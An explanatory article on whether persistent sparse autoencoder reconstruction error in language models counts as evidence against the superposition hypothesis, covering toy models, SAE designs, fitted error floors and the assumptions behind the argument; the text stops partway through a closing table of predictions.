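# Does persistent sparse autoencoder error count against the superposition hypothesis?

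## What does the superposition hypothesis say, and what is sparse autoencoder error?

According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer of an artificial neural network can hold far more pieces of information than it has dimensions, because each piece has its own direction in the layer's space and the directions may overlap a little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find those directions. SAEs have found millions of directions, many of them easy for people to interpret, but they do not reconstruct the first network's internal state exactly. The difference between that state and its reconstruction is the SAE error. The error has persisted as SAEs have grown, and researchers disagree about whether it counts against the hypothesis or only against SAEs.

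### Features, neurons and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for the input or, in a language model, for each token (a word or a piece of one). This list, called the activation, is a vector, which means it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "there is a dog's snout here". The term is loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that gave the hypothesis its present form, considers three working definitions and tentatively favours one.

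In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron, meaning its own entry in the list. Some neurons do work this way. The early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A monosemantic direction stands for only one feature and need not line up with any neuron.

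The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by writing the activation x as a weighted sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Each fⱼ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature on the current input. The features are in superposition when there are more directions than dimensions and nearly all of the aⱼ are zero on any one input, a condition called sparsity. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference. When one feature is present, a reading along an overlapping direction is slightly nonzero, as if a second feature were weakly present too. Sparsity keeps the interference tolerable because two overlapping features rarely occur together.

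The overlaps can be small. Bricken and colleagues focused on a layer with 512 neurons and a set of 4,096 directions. For those numbers, a classical inequality called the Welch bound allows the largest overlap to be as low as about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. There are also helpful results from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. If at most k of n features are present at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to recover them, given suitable directions and a strong enough recovery method.

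The scheme fails without sparsity, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with colours. Suppose red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and a colour is the sum of its three components along them. A dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink with components (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no later computation can tell them apart. If each colour can use at most two of the three components, each point represents only one colour, but the salmon pink is excluded because it uses all three.

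Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) separates two ideas that this literature calls "linear". The first is that features combine by addition, and that scaling a feature's representation makes the feature stronger. The second is that each feature occupies a single direction. A feature such as the day of the week could satisfy the first and still need a plane, with the days arranged around a circle. The sum above assumes both. The full claim that every activation is such a sum, apart from small noise, is much stronger than the claim that networks store at least some features in superposition.

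Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish even the narrow claim, so better evidence has to come from the feature directions themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie on perpendicular directions and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions still don't overlap and rotating them back restores the original. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

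### The toy models

Nobody knows the true features of a real network in advance, so Elhage and colleagues made some up. Each input in their experiments is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A small network squeezes the list a into an activation with only m dimensions, x = Wa, and then tries to restore it:

a′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

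The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimised the squared difference between a and a′, with more weight on features the experimenters had declared more important. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

With 20 features and 5 dimensions, the purely linear network represented the 5 most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15, regardless of sparsity. The network with the ReLU did the same when features were dense. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. These first formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in exactly opposite directions, and later formed more complex arrangements. An experiment with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave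 similar results.

The reason is that the ReLU can remove interference between features. Suppose one feature is present and a second feature's direction points away from the first's. The reading for the second feature is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero and the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative offset b lets the ReLU remove small positive readings too. Serious errors remain only when several overlapping features occur in the same input, which sparsity makes rare. In a linear network, the interference always adds more error than representing the extra feature removes.

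Elhage and colleagues also found that a model switches abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, like a phase change in physics. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed regular shapes, including triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their set-up.

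These experiments show that superposition can arise in a trained network, and under what conditions. They leave open whether those conditions hold in real networks. The toy models have a list of separate features, their sparsity and a linear map into the activation built in, so they could not have revealed a network that holds information in some other form. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later mathematical work supports the toy results but does not settle whether they generalize. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, derived upper and lower bounds on the reconstruction loss that are tight when features are very sparse. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for well-spread directions and features that are either on or off, the same formula identifies which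 features are present with high probability, as long as the average number present is no more than about m/log n. Their limit for guaranteed success on every input is lower, on the order of √m.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand, and it shows how much depends on the method of reading features back. Take two features that are independent of each other. Each has the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The activation is a single number, and the two features share it by pointing in opposite directions:

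x = a₁ − a₂

The first way to try to recover a₁ is with a linear readout, the best straight-line prediction of a₁ from x. The variance of a₁ is p(1 − p). The variance of x is twice that, because the other feature contributes an equal amount, which is noise when predicting a₁. The best line therefore explains exactly half the variance of a₁ for every p, so greater sparsity does not improve the linear readout.

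Now use ReLU(x) as the estimate of a₁ and ReLU(−x) as the estimate of a₂. If neither feature is present, x is 0 and both estimates are right. If only the first is present, x is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0, again right, and the mirror case works too. The readout fails only when both features are present, since they cancel to x = 0 and both estimates come out as absent. That happens with probability p². Dividing this error by the variance gives the explained fraction for each feature:

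R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is about 89% at p = 0.1 and about 99% at p = 0.01. It approaches 100% as the features become rarer, but the linear readout would do better for features present more than a third of the time. Superposition can also reduce the network's error. If the network stored only the first feature and always guessed "absent" for the second, its total squared error would be p. With both features in superposition, the total is 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below one half and fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

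Shi and colleagues conclude that a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a feature is missing. Whether a feature counts as recoverable depends on how often it occurs and on the kind of decoder allowed. An SAE is one fairly simple kind of decoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from a large collection of activations. This is an old problem called dictionary learning, and an SAE is an approximate method for it that takes relatively little compute. The SAE is a network with one hidden layer. Researchers call its hidden units latents, to distinguish them from the features they may or may not match. Each latent has its own direction in activation space, and these directions together form the dictionary. The dictionary's width, which is the number of latents, is usually many times the number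 of dimensions of the activation.

Given an activation x, the SAE's encoder computes one number for each latent, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus an offset. An activation function then sets most of these numbers to zero, leaving a sparse list z. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its value in z and adds the results, plus a constant offset, to produce the reconstruction x̂.

Designs differ mostly in the middle step. The earliest SAEs for language models used the ReLU, which leaves many latents active unless something discourages it. Their training loss therefore contains a penalty on the total of the latent values:

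loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the squared length of the difference between activation and reconstruction, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on latent activity. Because this penalty falls when latent values shrink, training makes them smaller than accurate reconstruction requires. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid the problem with TopK, an activation function that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. This makes the penalty unnecessary and leaves squared error as the main term in the loss. A third design, JumpReLU, gives each latent a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, smaller ones become zero, and the loss penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size.

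The encoder is weak by design. More powerful methods search for the best sparse sum separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several but decided against them, partly because SAEs scale better to very large data sets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the network itself cannot access.

The SAE error is what the reconstruction leaves out:

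SAE error = x − x̂

An invented example shows how it arises. Let the activation be x = (3, 4, 1), and let the dictionary hold four directions: (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0, −0.8). Suppose the encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, and all offsets are zero unless stated otherwise. This gives 5, 0, 1 and −2.6. The result depends on the activation function applied to these numbers.

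| Activation function | Latent values z | Reconstruction x̂ | SAE error | Squared length of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with an encoder offset of −0.5 | 4.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | (2.7, 3.6, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| TopK with k = 1 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | (3, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.8 | 5, 0, 1, 0 | (3, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the first row, the SAE uses the right two directions, and all of the error is shrinkage. In the second, the limit of one active latent removes a real component. The last row is exact only because the activation happens to equal 5 times the first direction plus 1 times the third.

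Two numbers summarise an SAE's behaviour over many activations. L0 is the average number of active latents. If every activation behaved like the one in the example, L0 would be 2 for the first and third rows and 1 for the second. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared length of the SAE error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that is no better than always guessing the mean. If the activations in the example had mean zero and an average squared length of 26, like x, an average squared error of 1 would give an FVU of 1/26, or about 0.04. Real SAEs often have a higher FVU. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, an FVU of at most 0.35, with fewer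 than 300 latents active on an average token.

An FVU means little without the L0 and the width. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything with a single active latent, by having a direction for every possible activation, and would reveal no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial once the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. A small error also doesn't guarantee that the SAE has detected the features that are present. In the one-dimensional example, the activation is 0 when both features are present. An SAE with the two correct directions reconstructs that 0 perfectly with no latent active, so its error is zero even though it has missed both features.

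Some papers call SAE error "dark matter", which can mislead because the term has two meanings. Anthropic's 2024 update used it for features too rare for any feasible SAE to find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses it for all the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained, whatever the cause.

### Why the error became a question

The superposition hypothesis originally motivated SAEs. Templeton and colleagues describe dictionary learning as the natural approach if one already believes that features are directions in superposition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) suppose that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown "ground truth" directions, then build an SAE to match.

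The early work was also a kind of test. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Anthropic's interpretability team hoped either to find superposition in real networks or to make "a significant update against this decoding approach". By that wording, a failure would have counted against dictionary learning but not against superposition itself. Many researchers counted the eventual results in favour of the hypothesis as well as the method. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that it is "possible to resolve superposition in language models". They had a language model describe what each SAE direction responds to, then scored how well the descriptions predicted its activity. SAE directions scored higher than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Engels and colleagues cite SAEs' success in accounting for much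 of the variance as recent empirical support for the idea that activations are sparse sums of directions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likewise treats SAEs' advantage over older methods as strong evidence that the idea fits the data statistically. Bricken and colleagues, however, left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

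If good reconstruction counts as support for the superposition hypothesis, poor reconstruction should matter too. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of progressively larger SAEs, and the curves fitted much better with a constant term, which represents error that widening the SAE would not remove. They had not been sure beforehand that there should be such a term, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Engels and colleagues saw this as a problem for the whole project of explaining networks from the bottom up, since it implied that even very large SAEs might fail to capture parts of the activation.

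SAE error is only indirect evidence about how a network represents information. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that SAE results reflect the method's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when its assumptions about the features are false. An SAE fits a sparse sum to any activations it is given, and the error may come from information that the network stores in another form or from a sparse sum that the SAE failed to find.

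## How large is the error, and does it vanish as dictionaries grow?

SAEs for large language models usually leave between a fifth and a third of the activation variance unexplained. Widening the dictionary lowers that share, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Curves fitted to the results level off at around a fifth instead of reaching zero.

### Measured error

Templeton and colleagues report an FVU of at most 0.35 for all three of their Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, which had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, so we can't tell from this bound how much the extra width helped. The SAEs also differed less in size than these widths suggest, because roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of their latents, respectively, were dead, meaning that they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had only about 12 million working latents.

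Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs of four widths on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between activations. With an average of 32 active latents, the lowest FVU was 0.35 at 16 thousand latents, 0.32 at 32 thousand, 0.30 at 64 thousand and 0.28 at 128 thousand. An eightfold increase in width reduced the error by about a fifth.

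The error also depends on the network and the layer. At 32 thousand latents, Koriagin and colleagues measured an FVU of 0.29 at layer 5 of the same model and 0.30 at layer 25. For three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, the FVU at that width ranged from 0.20 for the smallest (1.7 billion parameters) to 0.26 for the largest (8 billion). Gao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in models built like GPT-4. With the same number of active latents, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

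Allowing more active latents can make a bigger difference than any of these. A JumpReLU SAE with 32 thousand latents, about 100 of them active, had an FVU of 0.24 on layer 15 of the Llama model. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs of the same width and training length, with 32 active latents, both had an FVU of 0.32. The JumpReLU SAE also differed in design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

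In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained TopK SAEs on representations from various text and image models. They judged the leftover variance small and cited it as support for the assumption that each input has only a few attributes. Their experiments included dictionaries of 16,384 latents with 128 active at once, four times as many active latents as in most of the Llama experiments. Whether a residual counts as small depends on how many latents can be active, and the field has no agreed threshold.

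### The power law and its constant

If the error followed a plain power law, every doubling of the width would multiply it by the same factor. The results would form a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the error would approach zero. The constant that Gao and colleagues added makes the line flatten. It improved the fit both when they aimed for the lowest error possible with a given amount of computation and when they trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling. The second case matters more here because it largely excludes error that longer training would remove.

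For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted one formula to the width n and the number of active latents k together. With its coefficients rounded, it is:

FVU = 0.61 × k^0.26 × n^(−α) + 0.27 × k^(−0.085), where α = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

As the dictionary widens, the first term shrinks and the error approaches the second term, which does not depend on the dictionary's width. The second term is therefore the error floor for a given k. The floor is about 0.20 with 32 active latents (k = 32) and about 0.18 with 128, and each doubling of k lowers it by only about 6%. The formula holds only when k is far below the number of dimensions.

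The formula also implies that the error approaches the floor slowly. At 16 million latents, the width of the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, it gives an FVU of about 0.30 for k = 32, and a third of that error lies above the floor. Halving the part above the floor would require a dictionary about 70 times wider for k = 32 and about 23 times wider for k = 128.

Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs, and at each width chose the one with L0 closest to 60. The error came from about 247,000 activations. They left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Shi and colleagues give the resulting curve as:

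FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317)

At 16 thousand latents the second term is 0.125 and the total FVU is about 0.31. At one million they are 0.034 and 0.22. On this curve, widening the dictionary from one million to one billion latents would reduce the second term to 0.004 and the total to 0.19, removing only about a seventh of the remaining error. Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it cannot. They found that only the predictable part shrinks with width at this layer.

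Koriagin and colleagues fitted a slightly more complex formula to 96 training runs on the Llama model. It has one term for limited width, another for limited training data, and a constant. The constant corresponds to an error floor of 0.24 when an average of 32 latents are active.

| Network and layer | Active latents | Width | FVU | Fitted floor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | under 300 | 1 million to 34 million | at most 0.35 | none | Templeton and colleagues |
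| GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 32 | 16 million | 0.30 (from the fit) | 0.20 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 128 | 16 million | 0.23 (from the fit) | 0.18 | Gao and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | about 60 | 16 thousand to 1 million | 0.31 to 0.22 (from the fit) | 0.19 | Engels and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 32 on average | 16 thousand to 128 thousand | 0.35 to 0.28 | 0.24 | Koriagin and colleagues |
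| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | about 100 | 32 thousand | 0.24 | none | Koriagin and colleagues |

Small differences between the rows mean little because the studies measured error differently. Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, all of which Engels and colleagues would have left out. Gao and colleagues also rescaled every activation to the same length before measuring the error, as Koriagin and colleagues did. Without that step, a few unusually long activations can dominate the average.

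The fitted floors are nevertheless fairly close to one another, which is some evidence that the flattening is not specific to one network or SAE design. The estimated rates at which the error approaches its floor as width grows differ widely. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about four times the width on the Llama fit, nine times on the Gemma fit and 70 times on the GPT-4 fit with k = 32. This spread may partly reflect real differences between the networks, but part of it may come from the fitting, which estimates the rate and the floor together, so that a mistake in one distorts the other.

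### How firm is the floor?

All three floors are extrapolations, lower than any error that the same researchers measured at the same sparsity. The Gemma curve can be compared with a power law that has no constant and passes through the curve's values at 16 thousand and one million latents. Between those two sizes, the curves never differ by more than about 0.01. At one billion latents, however, the power law without a constant gives an FVU of 0.12, compared with 0.19 on the Gemma curve, and it keeps falling towards zero. Small irregularities in the measured SAEs could therefore have a large effect on the estimated floor.

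Gemma Scope has such irregularities. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the law of Gao and colleagues separately to each layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 SAEs. Only six of the 68 layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a constant, and no layer had more than seven. The team also had to discard about 9% of the data points at those six layers, concentrated at the two largest widths. At some of these points the error rose with width, which no version of the law allows.

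Short training probably adds error to the widest SAEs. Gemma Scope's SAEs with one million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, four times as many as those with 16 thousand. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4 SAEs, the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as width^0.65. If the same rule holds here and 4 billion tokens were enough for the smaller SAEs, the larger ones needed about 60 billion and got roughly a quarter of that. Extra error at the wide end of a curve makes it look flatter, so the true floor at layer 20 may be lower than 0.186. Longer training reduced the error in the Llama experiments, where the best FVU with 128 thousand latents fell from 0.33 after 128 million training tokens to 0.29 after 640 million and 0.28 after 1.28 billion.

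There is also evidence for the constant. Zaher and colleagues compared the law with three alternative formulas at each of six layers, using a standard score that rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters. At least two of the alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, fall to zero at infinite width. The version with a constant scored best at five of the six layers. But the comparison covers only widths that exist, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist at infinite width. The choice of formula also changes the rest of the fit considerably. At the three layers of the smaller model, with 50 active latents, the exponent for width is 0.38 to 0.40 with a constant and 0.12 to 0.23 without one.

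Koriagin and colleagues tested their law on SAEs left out of the fit. When fitted to the three narrower dictionaries, the law predicted the error of the widest one well, provided the widest had trained for long enough. The widest dictionary was twice as wide as any in the fit. Both versions of the law they compared included a constant, so their results do not test whether one is needed.

The fitted constant, or floor, is best understood as the level at which the error seems to settle over a practical range of widths. It is not literally the error at infinite width, because an infinitely wide dictionary can have a direction for every possible activation, which makes its best achievable error zero. But the width needed to get close to zero in this way grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the activations fill, far beyond anything that people could train.

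Koriagin and colleagues say that level depends on the model, the layer, the way activations are rescaled, the training objective and the sparsity. In their results, for example, the JumpReLU SAE with about 100 active latents already had an FVU of 0.237 at 32 thousand latents, marginally below the 0.240 that the fit gives as the limit for 32 active latents at any width. Shi and colleagues add that the fitted limit has not been proved for other methods of recovering features, which might do better than an SAE on the same activations.

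No theorem derives the floor from superposition either. The nearest candidate is a version of the Welch bound on the total squared overlap between features. If d features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and d is larger than m, the squared overlaps between different directions add up to at least d(d − m)/m. These overlaps limit how accurately a linear readout can recover the strength of each feature, whereas SAE error measures how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activation. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, an SAE with the right directions and strengths reproduces it exactly, however much the directions overlap. The bound also depends on d, the unknown number of features in the network, and not on the dictionary width, which researchers vary in the scaling experiments.

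## What would make the error evidence against the hypothesis?

The argument from SAE error to the failure of the superposition hypothesis is short:

If every activation were a sparse sum of monosemantic directions plus small noise, a wide enough SAE would reconstruct the activations almost exactly.

Error premise: SAEs do not rebuild the activations almost exactly, however wide they are.

Conclusion: Some activations are not sparse sums of monosemantic directions.

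The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. The error premise relies on extrapolated error floors and could be wrong, but the measured errors are large enough to make it a reasonable working assumption. Most of the disagreement is about the reconstruction premise.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) argues for the reconstruction premise. If features are sparse and combine linearly, compressed sensing implies that sparse coding can separate them, up to their order. The paper takes the linearity from identifiability theory, which studies when data determine a model's hidden variables. But Shi and colleagues point out that the relevant theorem assumes equal numbers of features and dimensions, which excludes superposition. Compressed sensing also assumes the feature directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. The reconstruction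 premise therefore needs further assumptions about both the network and the SAE.

### What the reconstruction premise assumes

The features have to combine by addition. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, treat this as an assumption separate from superposition. The assumption alone excludes nothing, because any activation with 4,096 entries is a weighted sum of 4,096 perpendicular directions, whatever the network does. The hypothesis is testable only if it also restricts the feature strengths, most importantly by requiring them to be sparse.

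It is less clear how sparse the strengths have to be. Suppose every activation is a sum of 40 equally strong and nearly perpendicular features. An SAE with one latent for each feature, but only 32 active at a time, must leave out eight of them. It loses a fifth of the activation's squared length, about as much as the fitted floors, even though the full claim is true. This example does not fit the GPT-4 results, because its floor would vanish once the SAE could use 40 latents, whereas the fitted floor fell only slightly between 32 and 128 active latents. Features of very unequal strength could produce a more gradual decline. Either way, the full claim remains indefinite until someone specifies how many features an activation may contain.

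The hypothesis also requires each feature to occupy a single direction, but a network can violate this assumption without producing much SAE error. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, no single direction represents them, but an SAE can cover the circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc. The error then shrinks as the number of latents grows, and Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone does not show that the error will persist. The SAE could even rebuild the circle almost perfectly without revealing that the days are in order. Jake Mendel argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis does not cover this order.

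Another assumption is that the features are recoverable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) separates this into two problems. The first is finding the feature strengths when the directions are known, which requires that no two sparse lists of strengths produce the same activation. This seems feasible for large language models with a nonlinear method. By the paper's calculation, with a million features and 100 active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout about 20,000, while a typical model has about 4,096. The second problem is finding the directions. Classical results show that this is possible if the data are sparse and varied enough, but they do not guarantee that a given training method will succeed.

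Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that an SAE had found the network's own feature directions. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two perpendicular features, in which the second occurs only when the first does. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs every activation exactly. A dictionary with one latent for "the first feature alone" and another for "both together" does too, with fewer active latents, but neither of its latents responds whenever the first feature is present. Researchers call this absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed the general feature. The reconstruction premise therefore requires only that some sparse dictionary fit the activations.

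Finally, training has to find such a dictionary if one exists. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs fail to recover the true features of synthetic data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the same kind of failure, although a slower search that used the true directions succeeded almost perfectly. The activations in such data are constructed as sparse sums, so SAEs can miss a sparse code that exists. An SAE can miss the true features and still reconstruct well, as absorption shows, but a training method that cannot find the true directions may not reach the smallest possible error.

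Shi and colleagues also list dictionary learning's assumption that each feature belongs to a single layer. This assumption matters less here, because a feature that develops over several layers doesn't necessarily cause error at any one of them.

The full claim of the superposition hypothesis assumes that features add together, that each has a single direction, and that their strengths are sparse. If one of these assumptions fails and causes the error, the full claim is false. The method also assumes that the directions can be recovered and that training succeeds, but a failure of either would not make the full claim false. A persistent error shows only that at least one of all these assumptions is wrong.

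### Which claim can the error touch?

The narrow claim, that networks store at least some features in superposition, could be true with almost any amount of SAE error. If an SAE explains 70% of the variance, superposition in that part would be enough to make the claim true, however the network stores the other 30%. The error also doesn't measure whether feature directions overlap. It could be large in a network that stores a few dense features alongside thousands of overlapping sparse ones, and almost zero in a network that stores sparse features along perpendicular directions, without superposition.

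Evidence for the narrow claim must be about particular features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines linear representation relative to a chosen list of features, so a layer can meet the definition for one list but not another. It also distinguishes between features in superposition that a linear decoder can recover and those that need a nonlinear decoder. SAE error is a single total over everything in the activation, so it can't be used to tell which features are linearly represented or which need a nonlinear decoder.

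The error can count against the full claim, but it tests only whether activations are sparse sums of directions, not whether those directions are monosemantic. An activation could be an exact sparse sum of directions that mean nothing to a person, or that each mean several things, and an SAE could still rebuild it perfectly.

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a related distinction in 2024. Under Smith's weak feature hypothesis, networks represent some features as directions, while under the strong hypothesis they represent everything this way. Engels and colleagues cite Smith's view that only the weak form has evidence. Smith mainly argues that finding many meaningful directions does not show that there is nothing else to find, particularly when researchers look only for directions. The weak hypothesis is weaker than the narrow claim because it does not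 require the directions to overlap.

Smith's case against the strong hypothesis includes objections that a small SAE error would not answer. A network might hold an internal quantity, like the counter in a program's loop, that has a direction but no clear meaning in terms of the input. Its behaviour might also depend on knowledge that it never represents explicitly. For example, a chess program that searches many moves ahead chooses the move that scores best in the search, and may not store the reason anywhere. Even an SAE with zero error would not capture all the knowledge that such a network uses.

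Shi and colleagues conclude from their 2026 survey that curved and dense representations, and the known failures of SAEs, limit methods for recovering features but don't refute superposition. They argue that superposition concerns how a network assigns features to directions, whereas most of the failures concern a tool for estimating those directions. This argument is right about the narrow claim, which is close to the survey's definition, but it doesn't protect the full claim. Dense activity contradicts the view that every activation is a sparse sum, so anyone defending that view can't treat it as only a limit of the method.

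Defenders of the narrow claim still need positive evidence for it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of AI models, write that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact" in large language models. They point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features without it too. They don't base their view on SAE error. If they are right, neither a large SAE error nor a small one settles the narrow claim.

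### How far should the error change anyone's mind?

Since the error cannot refute the full claim outright, it is better to treat it as evidence of limited strength. Its strength depends on how much more likely a floor is if the full claim is false than if it is true. In Bayesian terms:

odds after seeing the floor = odds before × P(floor if true) / P(floor if false)

Suppose the full claim starts at even odds, and a floor is 60% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Observing a floor would change the odds to 0.6/0.9, or two to three, so belief in the full claim would fall from 50% to 40%.

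The probability of seeing a floor if the full claim is true is as high as 60% because poor training, very rare features or too few active latents could still produce an apparent floor. The probability if the full claim is false is 90%, not 100%, because some departures from the claim, such as features on a circle, might leave no floor. If SAEs were nearly perfect at finding sparse codes, the 60% might drop to 5%, and observing a floor would then reduce belief in the full claim from 50% to about 5%. Most of the dispute over how much the floor matters is in effect about the first probability. Better evidence about how often SAEs fail on activations that really are sparse sums would help settle it.

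By the same numbers, a clear absence of a floor would have been stronger evidence than its presence. It would be 40% likely if the full claim were true and 10% likely if it were false, so it would raise belief in the claim from 50% to 80%. For the narrow claim, the likelihood of a floor depends much less on whether the claim is true. If a floor were 75% likely when the claim is true and 80% likely when it is false, finding one would lower belief only from 50% to 48%.

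An error floor in a second or third network should count for much less than the first, because the SAEs for GPT-4, Gemma and Llama have similar encoders and training objectives. If a shared weakness of the method caused the first floor, it probably caused the others too. Applying the first calculation three times, once per network, would reduce belief in the full claim to about 23%, but this would wrongly treat the three results as independent.

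### Is the rare-feature explanation unfalsifiable?

Anthropic suggested in 2024 that networks may have many features too rare for any feasible SAE to find. One could object that no result would then count against the superposition hypothesis, because its defenders could attribute any error left by a larger SAE to even rarer features.

The objection is fair if defenders say only that "the rest is rare features." But rare features can explain a large error only if there are a very large number of them. In the invented network with 40 features per activation, an error of one fifth corresponds to eight missing features on an average token. If each occurs on only one token in a million, the network must have about eight million of them to average eight per token.

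Defenders of the superposition hypothesis can attribute the error to rare features that the SAE missed. If they are right, the error should fall as the dictionary widens, at a rate that matches how often the missing features occur. A second SAE trained on the error should also find new directions that people can interpret. If these results don't appear, defenders have to give up the rare-feature explanation, at least for most of the error.

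If one explanation for the error fails, supporters of the hypothesis could switch to another, such as poor training, and then to noise. To prevent this, they should agree, before seeing the results, on limits to how many features an activation may contain and how much of its variance may be noise. Without such limits, the hypothesis is compatible with any amount of error, so good reconstruction isn't evidence for it either.

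### What each explanation predicts

The main explanations of the error make different predictions about how it responds to changes in the SAE or the network. The table assumes that one explanation accounts for all of the error, but several may contribute.

| Change | Rare features | Compositional or curved structure | Failed optimisation | Noise or dense activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
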